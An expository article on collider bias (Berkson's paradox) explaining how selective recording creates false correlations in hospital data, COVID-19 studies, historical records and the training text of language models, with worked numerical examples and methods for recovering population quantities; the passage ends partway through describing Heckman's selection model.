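# Collider bias and spurious correlations created by what gets written down

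## How writing things down can create correlations

Collider bias is a false correlation between two traits that both affect whether an observer sees a case. The traits may be unrelated in the whole population, yet one predicts the other among the cases the observer sees. It is also called Berkson's paradox, after the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946. Written text can have the same problem. The record, meaning the text that people wrote, kept and made available for reading or training, contains only what someone thought worth writing about and someone else thought worth keeping. Some of the correlations in it come from those choices and don't exist in the world outside the text.

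An early example in computing comes from Cyc, a database of common sense that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His team had written about a million axioms by hand, according to Lenat's *CYC* (1995). Judging by MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a typical entry is that Isaac Newton is a famous historical figure who is no longer alive. Lenat said Cyc once "concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous", because all the people from earlier times in its database were famous. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) quotes the remark from a 1999 newspaper profile, Moody's *The Brain Behind Cyc*.

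The system's builder tells this as an anecdote, without numbers, but the error is easy to reconstruct. Someone entering facts about the seventeenth century would include Newton and leave out the farmhands in the next village, while facts about the present presumably included some ordinary people. Even if every entry was true, the conclusion would be false, because dead people got into the database only if they were famous.

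### Where a case can drop out

A reader today can read about a portrait painter who worked in a provincial town around 1850 only if someone wrote about her, perhaps in a newspaper notice, a letter or a sale catalogue, and someone kept that text while other families burned their letters and other newspapers were pulped. For a computer model to be trained on the text, a data curator, who assembles the training text, must also keep it. Curators discard a good deal, such as duplicates and bad scans.

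The recording rule is the probability that a case enters the record, given its traits. For the painter, it is the chance that someone writes about her, times the chance that someone keeps the written text, times the chance that the curator retains the surviving text. With chances of 20%, 10% and 50%, she has a 1% chance of ending up in the record. Her traits can affect any of these chances. Skill may earn her a review, and rich relatives may both arrange a review and preserve it. The record can depend on skill and relatives even if the curator ignores both, because the documents that reach the curator already reflect them.

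### Common causes, chains and common effects

Causal graphs are the usual tool for working out when this kind of selection misleads. They show each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) uses small medical examples that cover the three arrangements needed here.

- **Common cause.** Smokers tend to carry matches, and smoking causes lung cancer. Carrying matches therefore goes with lung cancer, although matches do nothing to the lungs. Smoking is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two of its effects correlated. If one looks at smokers and non-smokers separately, the correlation disappears.
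- **Chain.** Smoking causes heart disease, and doctors prescribe diuretics for heart disease. Smoking and diuretics go together, and this time the correlation reflects a real causal path. Among people with heart disease it disappears, if the diagnosis is the only route from smoking to the drug. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* warns against this adjustment for exactly that reason: it blocks part of a real effect.
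- **Common effect.** A certain genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and in the population the two are unrelated. Among heart patients they are not. A patient without the variant must have fallen ill for some other reason, and smoking is one of the likelier ones, so patients without the variant smoke more than patients with it.

Heart disease in the last example is a collider, a variable that two or more others cause. The name comes from causal diagrams, where the arrows from those causes meet at the collider. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has certain values. Conditioning on a collider can create a correlation between its causes, whereas conditioning on a common cause or the middle of a chain removes a correlation.

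Hernán and colleagues point out that the false correlation also appears among people who take the diuretic, because taking it is an effect of having heart disease. Conditioning on an effect of a collider is enough to create the correlation. This matters for text because inclusion in a training set is an effect of being written about, so a curator who drew documents from an archive at random would still pass on any false correlations the archive contained.

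Selection determines which cases are recorded. In the broad sense, selection bias is any difference this creates between the recorded cases and the population. Hernán and colleagues would reserve the term for the narrower problem of conditioning on a common effect, which is less ambiguously called "collider bias".

### Berkson's hospital

The classic example predates causal graphs. In the 1940s, some doctors removed gallbladders to treat diabetes because they believed gallbladder disease and diabetes were linked. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, argued that data on hospital patients could not show whether the diseases were connected, because each disease affects who becomes a patient.

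In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey works through a simplified version. Suppose that in a population of one million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have an inflamed gallbladder, independently. People with only one of the diseases have a 5% chance of being in the hospital sample, and people with neither have a 1% chance. People with both have a 9.75% chance, because either disease could put them there. The expected sample then contains 29 people with both diseases, 485 with diabetes only, 1,485 with gallbladder disease only and 9,603 with neither. In this sample, 5.7% of the diabetics have gallbladder disease, compared with 13.4% of everyone else. A doctor who saw only these patients might conclude that diabetes protects against gallbladder disease.

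Berkson himself compared the diabetics with patients who were in hospital for errors of eyesight, which is closer to how medical researchers choose a comparison group, as Kraus explains in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association Between a Characteristic and a Disease* (1954). His example was hypothetical. In *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy and a guide to a history* (2014), Snoep, Morabia and colleagues describe the debates that followed as often lively.

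The effect appears in real data, and it can run in either direction. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* gives odds ratios from a 1979 paper by David Sackett on respiratory disease and diseases of movement. An odds ratio is the odds of one trait among cases with a second trait, divided by its odds among cases without the second, so 1 means no association. The odds ratio was 1.06 in random samples of the general population, but 4.06 among members of those samples who had been in hospital in the previous six months. The false correlation was positive this time because people with both diseases were especially likely to be admitted. A 2016 hospital study of children, which Catalog of Bias also describes, found associations in both directions. Malaria appeared to protect against salmonella infection (odds ratio 0.4) when the comparison group was children without salmonella, and to raise the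 risk (1.9) when it was children with some other bacterial infection.

Selection can also reverse a real correlation. Downey found a correlation of 0.73 between the verbal and mathematics scores of about 1,400 young Americans who had taken the SAT, a college admissions test. When he kept only those whose two scores totaled at least 1320, as a hypothetical elite university might, the correlation fell to about −0.33.

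Kraus thought the warning had made people too suspicious of hospital data. He argued that people are hospitalized for disease, not for smoking itself. Suppose 60% of a population smokes, and smoking has no connection with lung cancer. If half the lung cancer patients and 0.5% of everyone else are in hospital, whether or not they smoke, then 60% of each hospital group will smoke. Lung cancer patients are heavily overrepresented in the hospital, but there is no false link between cancer and smoking there.

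### Wrong frequencies and false dependence

Kraus's case shows the difference between two distortions that people often confuse. First, a record can give the wrong frequency for a single trait, for example by overrepresenting lung cancer, murders or geniuses. Gordon and Van Durme call the gap between how often people write about something and how often it occurs "reporting bias", and most complaints about unrepresentative text are about this. Second, a record can create false dependence, making one trait look informative about another when it is not in the population. Collider bias is a distortion of the second kind.

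In an invented population of 10,000 people, 10% are skilled at their work and 10% are well connected, independently of each other. Writers and archivists record half of the people who have at least one of these traits and 1% of those who have neither.

| | Population | Recording probability | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and well connected | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Skilled only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
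| Well connected only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,031 |

Skilled people make up 48% of the record (500 of 1,031) but only 10% of the population. The relationship between skill and connections is distorted even more. Only 10% of the skilled people in the record are well connected (50 of 500), compared with 85% of the unskilled (450 of 531). The odds ratio is 1 in the population but 0.02 in the record. A historian with these files would have good statistical grounds for saying that skilled people were much less likely to be well connected than unskilled people, even though skill and connections are independent in the population of 10,000.

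The 10% is correct. A skilled person has a 50% chance of entering the record with or without connections, so the skilled people in the record are a fair sample of all skilled people. The error comes entirely from the unskilled, because the record includes half of those with connections and almost none of those without.

Suppose instead that connections don't affect who enters the record, which includes half of the skilled and 1% of everyone else. The record then has 50 people with both traits, 450 with skill only, 9 with connections only and 81 with neither. Skilled people make up 85% of it, an even greater exaggeration than before. But 10% of the skilled are well connected (50 of 500), and so are 10% of the unskilled (9 of 90). The record overstates how common skill is without creating a false correlation between skill and connections, as in Kraus's hospital.

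The opposite can happen too, though it requires carefully chosen numbers. Suppose the record includes 80% of the people with both traits, 35% of those with exactly one and 40% of those with neither. It then holds 3,950 people, of whom exactly 10% are skilled and 10% are well connected, as in the population. Yet 20% of the skilled people in the record are well connected, against 9% of the unskilled. So a record can match a census on how common each trait is and still be wrong about how the traits are related. The size of the false correlation depends on how the four recording probabilities compare with one another.

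### What a text predictor learns from this

A text predictor is a model trained to predict the next or missing words of recorded text. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of real text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually followed. The usual penalty for giving that word probability *p* is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows the preceding words in the training text.

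Suppose the record contains one short biography for each of the 1,031 people, and each mentions skill first and connections second. After a sentence about someone's poor workmanship, the model must predict whether the next sentence will mention powerful friends. If it gives that a probability of 85%, its average penalty over the unskilled biographies is about 0.43. If it gives 10%, the true figure for unskilled people in the population, its average penalty is about 1.97. Training therefore pushes the model towards the rate in the record and away from the rate in the population.

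The model did its task correctly, which was to predict biographies in which 85% of unskilled people are well connected. Gordon and Van Durme make a similar point about parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. A parser needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in writing, not on how often real cats meow. The error arises when someone asks the model about unskilled people in general and takes the continuation as an answer. The right figure is then 10%, which the 1,031 biographies don't contain. It would have to come from elsewhere, such as a census that was also in the training text, or post-training, the later stage in which developers use examples and feedback to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

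Collecting more biographies under the same recording rule would not remove the correlation. Hernán and colleagues distinguish chance associations, which shrink as a sample grows, from structural ones, which do not. Even with ten billion people, 85% of the unskilled people recorded would still be well connected, and a model would have more examples from which to learn the correlation.

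## Which recording rules create a correlation, and how strong it is

For two yes/no traits, four probabilities determine how far the record distorts the relationship between them: the chances of being recorded for people with both traits (s₁₁), only the first (s₁₀), only the second (s₀₁) and neither (s₀₀).

### The selection factor

Suppose the population contains n₁₁ people with both traits, n₁₀ with only the first, n₀₁ with only the second and n₀₀ with neither. The population odds ratio is n₁₁n₀₀/(n₁₀n₀₁). On average the record contains n₁₁s₁₁ people with both traits, n₁₀s₁₀ with only the first, and so on, so its odds ratio is

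(n₁₁s₁₁ × n₀₀s₀₀) / (n₁₀s₁₀ × n₀₁s₀₁) = population odds ratio × s₁₁s₀₀/(s₁₀s₀₁).

The last fraction is the selection factor. It is 0.5 × 0.01/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.02 in the invented population of 10,000 and 0.39 in Downey's version of Berkson's hospital. Sackett's odds ratios, as reported by Catalog of Bias, give a factor of about 3.8 (4.06 divided by 1.06), but that figure is rough because it relies on only 257 hospitalized people.

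Doubling everyone's chance of entry would leave the factor unchanged. The factor also doesn't depend on how common the traits are, as long as the association is measured with an odds ratio. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derived the same factor for independent traits, along with formulas for other measures, such as the difference between two percentages. The size of the bias on those measures depends on how common the traits are, but its direction is always the same as for the odds ratio.

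### Either trait, both traits, or separate hurdles

The table applies the formula to four recording rules, each of which gives people with neither trait a 1% chance of entry.

| Rule | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Selection factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either trait suffices | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Both are needed | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 50 |
| Each trait adds to the chance | 14% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.28 |
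| Each trait multiplies the chance | 50% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1 |

The false correlation is negative when either trait is enough to get someone recorded, as with the gene and smoking among heart patients, and positive when both are needed. For example, a directory of prize-winning painters might list skilled painters whom a patron nominated, plus a few who got in by mistake. A painter in the directory without a patron must have got in by mistake, and is probably unskilled too. Without any mistakes, everyone in the directory would have both traits and there would be no correlation to calculate.

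When each trait multiplies the chance of being recorded by a fixed factor, the odds ratio is unbiased. With 10% of people skilled and 10% well connected, as before, the record would contain 50 people with both traits, 90 with skill only, 45 with connections only and 81 with neither. About 36% of the skilled people in the record are well connected, and the share is the same among the unskilled, so the traits are uncorrelated even though both are far more common in the record than in the population.

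To rule out a false correlation, the traits' effects on the probability of recording must multiply. Saying that "the traits act independently on recording" is not precise enough, because it could also describe effects that add. In the third row, each trait adds a fixed number of percentage points whether or not the other is present, and the factor is still 0.28.

Two traits have multiplying effects on the chance of entering the record when each matters at a different hurdle. For example, a painter's skill might affect only whether someone writes about her, and her family's wealth only whether someone keeps the text. Her chance of entry is then a number that depends on skill times a number that depends on wealth, so the factor is 1. If wealth also buys reviews, both traits affect the first hurdle, and the factor there may not be 1. The factor for the whole path is the product of the factors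 at each hurdle, so two hurdles with a factor of 0.5 each give 0.25.

Hernán and colleagues describe a medical version in which surgery affects only deaths from a tumor and a gene affects only deaths from heart attacks. If the two kinds of death are otherwise unrelated, surgery and the gene are unrelated among the survivors but correlated among the dead. Hernán and colleagues note that conditioning on a collider always creates a correlation for at least one of its values. In the last row of the table, the odds ratio among the people missing from the record is about 0.58.

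The result extends beyond yes/no traits. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, wrote the logarithm of the recording chance as the sum of a term for each trait and an interaction term between them. If the interaction term is zero, the traits' effects on the recording chance multiply, and regression slopes for continuous outcomes and counts are unbiased, as odds ratios are. Otherwise, the bias in a slope is proportional to the interaction term. A recorded risk ratio, which divides the probability of an outcome in one group by its probability in another, can be wrong even when the effects multiply if the traits really are related, because the record may overstate how common the outcome is.

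Someone who knows only roughly how recording works can sometimes infer the direction of the bias. According to *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016), if both traits raise the chance of being recorded, or both lower it, and having both adds no extra boost beyond their separate effects, the recorded odds ratio is at or below the true one. If such a record shows a positive association, selection did not create it.

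### Scores and cutoffs

Skill and connections vary by degree, and writers may record people whose overall prominence passes some level. Suppose two such traits, X and Y, are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and writers record a person only if the standardized sum Z = (X + Y)/√2 exceeds a cutoff t.

The standardized difference D = (X − Y)/√2 is independent of Z, so the cutoff leaves its variance at 1. The variance of Z falls from 1 to 1 − δ, because the record has lost everyone below t. Here δ = λ(λ − t), and λ is the height of the normal curve at t divided by the share of people recorded. Since X = (Z + D)/√2 and Y = (Z − D)/√2, the covariance of X and Y in the record is half the variance of Z minus half the variance of D, which is −δ/2. Each trait has variance (2 − δ)/2. Dividing the first by the second gives a recorded correlation of

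−δ/(2 − δ).

For a record of the top half, t is 0, λ is 0.798 and δ is 0.637, so the correlation is −0.47. For the top 5%, t is 1.645, λ is 2.063 and δ is 0.862, so the correlation is −0.76. It is negative because recorded people have similar totals, so someone with more of one trait tends to have less of the other. This effect can hide a real relationship, since two traits with a true correlation of +0.76 would show no correlation in a record of the top 5%.

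Whether a painter gets a notice also depends on luck, an editor's mood and traits other than these two. If these other factors add normally distributed noise to the score, and the two traits account for a share k of the score's variance, then kδ replaces δ in the formula.

| Share recorded | No noise | Noise is half the variance | Noise is 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.47 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
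| 10% | −0.71 | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| 5% | −0.76 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| 1% | −0.82 | −0.29 | −0.05 |

Noise limits how strong the correlation can get, however strict the cutoff. If noise makes up half the variance in the score that decides who is recorded, the correlation never gets stronger than −0.33. This matters for fame, where the cutoff is extremely strict but many things besides any two traits decide who passes it.

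### Cutoffs that differ between groups

Writers may also hold one group to a higher standard than another. Suppose that painters' skill follows the same bell curve in the capital and the provinces, but critics write about the best 20% in the capital and only the best 5% in the provinces. The recorded painters would then average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean in the capital and 2.06 in the provinces, and a reader would conclude that provincial painters were better. If the two groups were equally large, provincial painters would make up only a fifth of the record, so they would also seem rarer than they were.

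The gap comes entirely from painters whose skill lies between the two cutoffs. Critics write about every painter above the provincial cutoff, wherever they live, so comparing only those painters would be fair.

If each region's critics applied the same cutoff as before to the sum of skill and connections, the correlation between the two traits would be −0.64 in the capital and −0.76 in the provinces. A historian might then look for a social reason why connections worked differently in the two places, even though only the cutoffs differed.

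Something similar may have happened with COVID-19 tests. In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (2020), Griffith, Morris and colleagues suggest that people whom public messages had trouble reaching, for example because of a language barrier, may have waited until they were sicker to get tested. Those among them who tested positive would then appear to be at greater risk of severe illness, even if the disease was no worse in their group.

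### Selection further away from the traits

A curator who draws at random from existing biographies reproduces their false correlation in full, but one who also adds people by another route weakens it. In the example where either trait suffices, suppose she keeps half of the people who have biographies and commissions new ones for 5% of those who don't. The chance of entry is then 27.5% for people with at least one of the traits and 5.45% for people with neither. The factor rises from 0.02 to about 0.20, much closer to 1, even though she adds only a small share of the people earlier writers left out.

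Selection can also link two traits when neither affects recording. Hernán and colleagues imagine a study of exercise and heart disease that includes only firefighters. People who enjoy physical activity exercise more and are more likely to become firefighters. Parents' social position affects both whether someone becomes a firefighter and, through childhood diet, their risk of heart disease. Being a firefighter is therefore a collider between enjoyment of activity and parents' social position. Among firefighters, those two causes become correlated, and so do exercise and heart disease, which depend on them. The resulting error is usually called M-bias because the arrows form an M when the two causes are drawn at the top and the collider at the bottom, between the two traits.

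M-bias tends to be weak because the correlation passes along four arrows. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) derives its size in linear models when a researcher adjusts for the collider in a regression. If the correlations along the four arrows are a, b, c and d, with a and b on the side of the presumed cause, the bias is −abcd/(1 − (ab)²). With all four at 0.2 this is −0.0016, and with all four at 0.3 it is −0.0082. The bias becomes large when the arrows are very strong. With all four at 0.7, close to the highest value the model allows for four equal correlations, it is −0.32.

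A strict cutoff creates a stronger spurious correlation than a regression adjustment does, but the correlation is still weaker between traits that are only indirectly linked to what gets recorded. In a noiseless record of the top 5%, the two background causes have a correlation of −0.76. Two traits that each have a correlation of 0.3 with a different one of those causes have a correlation of only about −0.04.

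### How large the bias is in published work

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about how strong collider bias is, and Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, answer that "it depends". They cite a 2003 analysis in which Sander Greenland found that collider bias can be about as large as confounding when both traits of interest affect the collider directly, but is smaller when one or both are linked to the collider only through a common cause.

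*Bounding bias due to selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) derives an upper limit on the bias that selective recording can cause. Suppose one trait affects recording, and a hidden factor affects both recording and the outcome. Banack and colleagues calculated the limit for 256 combinations of strengths for these effects. If each of the hidden factor's links has a risk ratio of 4, the risk ratio among recorded cases can be at most 5.2 times the true one. If each has a risk ratio of 2, the limit is about 1.8 times. The actual bias may be far below these limits. The limit is also lower if recorded cases have a higher risk of the outcome than unrecorded ones, both with and without the trait.

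Most simulations find small biases. Liu, Brookhart and colleagues simulated 178 scenarios in *Implications of m bias in epidemiologic studies*, and Ding and Miratrix cite the results as showing that M-bias is small in many realistic settings. Banack and colleagues report that it typically changes an estimate by less than 5%, but by 10% to 25% in some cases where the causes interact or are very common. A simulation of deaths from colorectal cancer, in *Associations of genetically predicted interleukin-6 and tumor necrosis factor signaling pathways*, produced an average bias of about 2%. *Collider Bias Is an Insufficient Explanation for the Inverse Obesity Paradox* examines an exposure that affects who gets a disease, and a hidden factor that affects both who gets it and how it turns out. The bias was substantial only when all three effects were strong. When the exposure only slightly affected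 who got the disease (an odds ratio of 0.9), the bias stayed small even if the hidden factor's odds ratios were as high as 6.

A small bias can still mislead in a large sample. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of nine million, about 500,000 of whom joined a study. A physical trait and an outcome each affected who joined, with odds ratios of up to 1.8 per standard deviation. A genetic score had a correlation of 0.3 with the trait and no connection with the outcome. Among those who joined, the score predicted the outcome with a slope of −0.008, which is negligible for most purposes. Yet none of the 95% confidence intervals from 100 repetitions included the true value of zero.

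The same researchers found a possible real example in a British study of parents and children. In the full study, a genetic score for smoking was unrelated to whether mothers had a degree (odds ratio 1.01). In a subgroup chosen because the mothers and children had given DNA samples at several ages, the odds ratio was 1.20 (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.41). The interval barely excludes 1, so chance remains a plausible explanation.

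In some cases, collider bias could account for an entire finding. People with an inherited enzyme deficiency had appeared to be partly protected against cerebral malaria, with an odds ratio of 0.82. The case definitions excluded patients who had both cerebral malaria and severe anemia. According to *Collider bias and the apparent protective effect of glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase deficiency*, if the deficiency raised the risk of severe anemia and had no effect on cerebral malaria, that exclusion would be enough to produce the result. *Genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomization for informing disease therapeutics* reports a simulation of studies that include only patients. The share of 95% intervals that contained the true effect of zero fell from 90% to 35% as the shared causes of getting a disease and getting worse became stronger.

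Ding and Miratrix conclude that collider bias is generally a lesser worry than confounding. When researchers don't know whether a variable that precedes a treatment is a confounder or a collider, adjusting for it removes confounding but may add M-bias. Ding and Miratrix think adjusting is usually better. One reason is that if the two background causes in the M shape are even slightly correlated, the unadjusted estimate is biased too. When that correlation and the three others that matter are all 0.2, adjusting leaves about 71% as much bias as not adjusting.

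This seems right for the choice they consider, but it is less reassuring for written records. A researcher can leave a doubtful variable out of a regression, but a reader can't undo someone's choice of which lives to write about. The small numbers also come mostly from weak effects or from M shapes. Fame, skill and connections may directly and strongly affect who gets recorded, and Greenland found biases comparable to confounding in that case.

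### COVID-19 samples

Selection was direct and strong early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Griffith and colleagues describe a simplified version of British testing until late April 2020, in which only frontline health workers and people sick enough for hospital got a test. Either trait was enough to put a person in the sample, so the tested health workers include many mild cases, while everyone else is severely ill. Health work then appears to protect against severe disease, even if greater exposure to the virus makes health workers sicker. Griffith and colleagues offer this as an illustration, but *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes it as a finding of the early studies.

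"Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity" examined how selective testing was in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Only 1,410 of the study's 486,967 participants had test data at that point. Of 2,556 characteristics, 811 were associated with having been tested, including frailty, medications, air pollution and ancestry. If infection also affected who got a test, any of these could have appeared related to infection through selection alone. The associations are a reason to suspect bias, but they don't measure it. The bias could still be zero for a characteristic if its effect and the effect of infection multiplied together in determining the probability of being tested.

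Griffith and colleagues also examined a report that smokers were less likely to have COVID-19. About 27% of the general population smoked, compared with 5% of the sample. They assumed that smoking had no effect on infection and tried many combinations of selection effects that fit those percentages. In 40% of the combinations, selection alone at least doubled or halved the odds ratio. The 40% is a share of the combinations they tried, not the probability that selection explains the report. It does show that the selection effects needed to produce such a change need not be unusual.

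Among users of a British symptom-tracking app, people who took ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, were twice as likely to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19, after adjustment for age, sex, weight, diabetes and heart disease. An earlier, smaller version of the data gave an odds ratio above four. But among users who had taken a COVID-19 test, the drugs looked mildly protective. A drug's effect should not vary that much between groups of the same app's users, and Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that people were selected into each group differently. The app researchers had checked for this and found that non-random participation was enough to produce the association they had reported.

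## What can be recovered about a population from a selected record

The invented record held 50 people with both skill and connections, 450 with skill only, 450 with connections only and 81 with neither. The traits were independent in the population it came from, but very different populations could have produced the same record. The percentages in the table are the chances of entering the record.

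| Population | Both | Skill only | Connections only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent traits, selective recording | 100 (50%) | 900 (50%) | 900 (50%) | 8,100 (1%) | 1 |
| Opposed traits, random recording | 500 (10%) | 4,500 (10%) | 4,500 (10%) | 810 (10%) | 0.02 |
| Positively related traits, selective recording | 1,000 (5%) | 900 (50%) | 900 (50%) | 8,100 (1%) | 10 |

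In the second population, 85% of unskilled people really are well connected, and the record is a fair sample. In the third, 53% of skilled people are well connected, compared with 10% of the unskilled. No calculation on the record could tell the three populations apart, because all three produce the same four numbers. More text wouldn't help, because each population would add biographies in the same proportions.

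*Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate Support* (2025) defines the set these three examples belong to as every combination of a population and a sampling rule that would produce the observed data. A quantity is recoverable if it has the same value throughout the set. Without assumptions about recording, the odds ratio between skill and connections could be almost anything. Assumptions and outside facts help by ruling out some combinations.

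### Knowing which traits affect recording

A population quantity can sometimes be recovered from a selected record if we know which variables affect recording, even if we don't know how strongly. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, showed when this is possible for P(Y given X), the probability of an outcome Y among people with a trait X. They add a variable S to the causal graph, which is 1 for cases in the record and 0 for the rest. P(Y given X) is recoverable from the record alone if and only if the graph makes S independent of Y once X is known. This means that among people with the same X, those with and without the outcome must be equally likely to enter the record. The share of them with the outcome is then the same in the record as in the population.

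If the condition fails, no method can recover P(Y given X) without further assumptions or data. The proof for the simplest failure uses two populations, much like the table above. In the first, half of the people with a given X have the outcome, and writers record a fraction α of those with it and a fraction β of those without it. People with the outcome then make up α/(α + β) of the record. A second population would leave the same record if α/(α + β) were its true share and recording were random. With α at 50% and β at 5%, the true share is 50% in the first population and 91% in the second.

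The odds ratio can be recovered in more situations, because it is the same whether one compares Y across values of X or X across values of Y. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, derived a necessary and sufficient graphical condition for recovering it. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) explains that, in the simplest graphs, the odds ratio can be recovered as long as recording does not depend on both X and Y.

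### Recording by cause, by outcome, or by both

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 painters trained at an academy. Forty percent of the trained painters prosper, compared with 10% of the untrained, which gives an odds ratio of 6. Writers record half of the painters they favor and 5% of the rest.

| Writers favor | Trained, prosperous | Trained, poor | Untrained, prosperous | Untrained, poor | Trained who prosper | Untrained who prosper | Odds ratio |
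|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Population) | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 7,200 | 40% | 10% | 6 |
| The trained | 400 | 600 | 40 | 360 | 40% | 10% | 6 |
| The prosperous | 400 | 60 | 400 | 360 | 87% | 53% | 6 |
| Anyone trained or prosperous | 400 | 600 | 400 | 360 | 40% | 53% | 0.6 |

If recording depends only on training, the record gives the right chance of prospering for both trained and untrained painters. It still gives the wrong frequencies for single traits. For example, 71% of recorded painters are trained, compared with 20% of all painters.

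If recording depends only on prosperity, the recorded percentages of trained and untrained painters who prospered are both far too high, but the odds ratio is right. Statisticians call this outcome-dependent sampling. Epidemiologists use it deliberately in case-control studies, in which they recruit people who have a disease and a comparison group who don't, then ask both about past exposures. Recovering the true percentages requires one number from outside the record, the base rate of the outcome. In the record, half of the prosperous painters and one in seven of the poor ones are trained, and both shares are correct for the population. If a tax register shows that 1,600 of the 10,000 painters prospered, then 800 of those were trained, as were 1,200 of the 8,400 poor painters. So 800 of the 2,000 trained painters prospered, or 40%.

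Knowing the base rate of training would also be enough. Bareinboim and Pearl's 2011 paper of the same title reports that the ratio of the two risks and the difference between them can be recovered from knowing how common X (here, training) is. In this example, half of the painters who prospered had trained, as had one seventh of those who didn't prosper. If 20% of all painters had trained, then 16% must have prospered.

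Base rates are no longer enough to recover the relationship between two traits when both affect recording. In the last row, training appears to make painters less likely to prosper. A historian who knew both base rates could reweight the record until 20% of its painters were trained and 16% were prosperous, but the odds ratio would stay at 0.6. In the reweighted record, 11% of trained painters and 17% of untrained ones prosper, so the relationship is still in the wrong direction. The odds ratio would be right if the two traits' effects on the chance of being recorded multiplied, but the arrows in a causal graph don't show whether they do.

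Outside data help more when they cover a variable that explains who gets recorded. Suppose writers ignore prosperity but record half of the painters in the capital and 5% of those in the provinces. Of the 8,000 untrained painters, 2,000 live in the capital, where 25% prosper, and 6,000 live in the provinces, where 5% do. The record then contains 1,300 untrained painters, 20% of whom are prosperous. Within each region, however, the recorded share who prosper matches the true share. A historian who learns from a census that a quarter of untrained painters lived in the capital can therefore calculate the true overall share as 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%.

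This is a case of the second theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. If a set of variables C makes recording independent of Y among people with the same X and C, and if outside data show how common each value of C is for each X, then

P(y given x) = Σ P(y given x, c, recorded) × P(c given x),

where the sum runs over the values of C. The theorem is only as good as the claim that C explains the whole link between prosperity and recording. If critics in the capital also preferred painters who sold well, the calculation would give a wrong answer with no sign of trouble. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) extends the use of outside data to causal effects when confounding is present as well.

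Sometimes a variable inside the record is enough to recover an association in the population. In the 1970s, researchers disputed whether studies had overestimated the link between estrogen treatment and cancer of the womb lining. Estrogen can cause bleeding, and bleeding sends women to a doctor, who may then find a cancer that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Bareinboim and Pearl show that if estrogen affects entry into the study only through bleeding, comparing women with the same bleeding status recovers the odds ratio, even though cancer also affects entry. Similarly, if training affected whether painters received a biography only through, say, membership in an exhibiting society, one could compare painters with the same membership status.

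These results assume that the causal graph is known. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) drops that requirement. Its algorithm takes a partly known graph, such as other programs infer from data, and finds a formula for a causal effect whenever there is one that holds for every graph still possible. But the formula gives the effect only within the selected population. For painters, that would be the effect of training among those who got into the record.

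### Bounds

When nobody knows how the missing cases differ from the recorded ones, researchers can calculate the answer under the most extreme assumptions about the missing cases and report the range between the results. *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (2026) credits the economist Charles Manski with pioneering this approach.

A historian with the last record in the table may know from a census that there were 2,000 trained and 8,000 untrained painters. The record includes 1,000 of the trained painters, 400 of whom prospered. If none of the missing 1,000 prospered, the true share of trained painters who prospered is 20%, and if all of them did, it is 70%. For untrained painters the range is 5% to 96%. The two ranges overlap, so the record doesn't show whether trained painters did better.

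The width of each range equals the share of painters missing from the record. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) notes that the range shrinks to a single number when no cases are missing and covers the whole scale when none are observed. It also shows that no narrower range is justified without more information.

A modest assumption can be enough to show which group did better. If the historian has reason to think that at most 15% of the unrecorded untrained painters prospered, the upper limit for untrained painters falls from 96% to 19%. This is just below the lower limit for trained painters, so trained painters must have done better. The historian still can't say by how much, but she can reach this conclusion without knowing how writers chose their subjects.

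### Assumptions about the shape of the data

The economist James Heckman took the opposite approach in 1979 and made strong assumptions to get a single answer. In his model, one equation gives the outcome, such as a painter's income, and another gives a score that determines whether she is recorded. Both are linear in the measured traits, with normally distributed noise, and the two noise terms may be correlated.

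To apply the method, the researcher first uses people inside and outside the record to estimate how the measured traits affect the chance of entry. This gives each recorded painter a value of λ, the ratio from the cutoff calculation, based on how likely someone with her traits was to enter. A poor provincial painter needed more luck or unmeasured talent to get in, so her λ is large. The researcher then adds λ to the regression of income on traits, so that the λ term accounts for the effect of selection.

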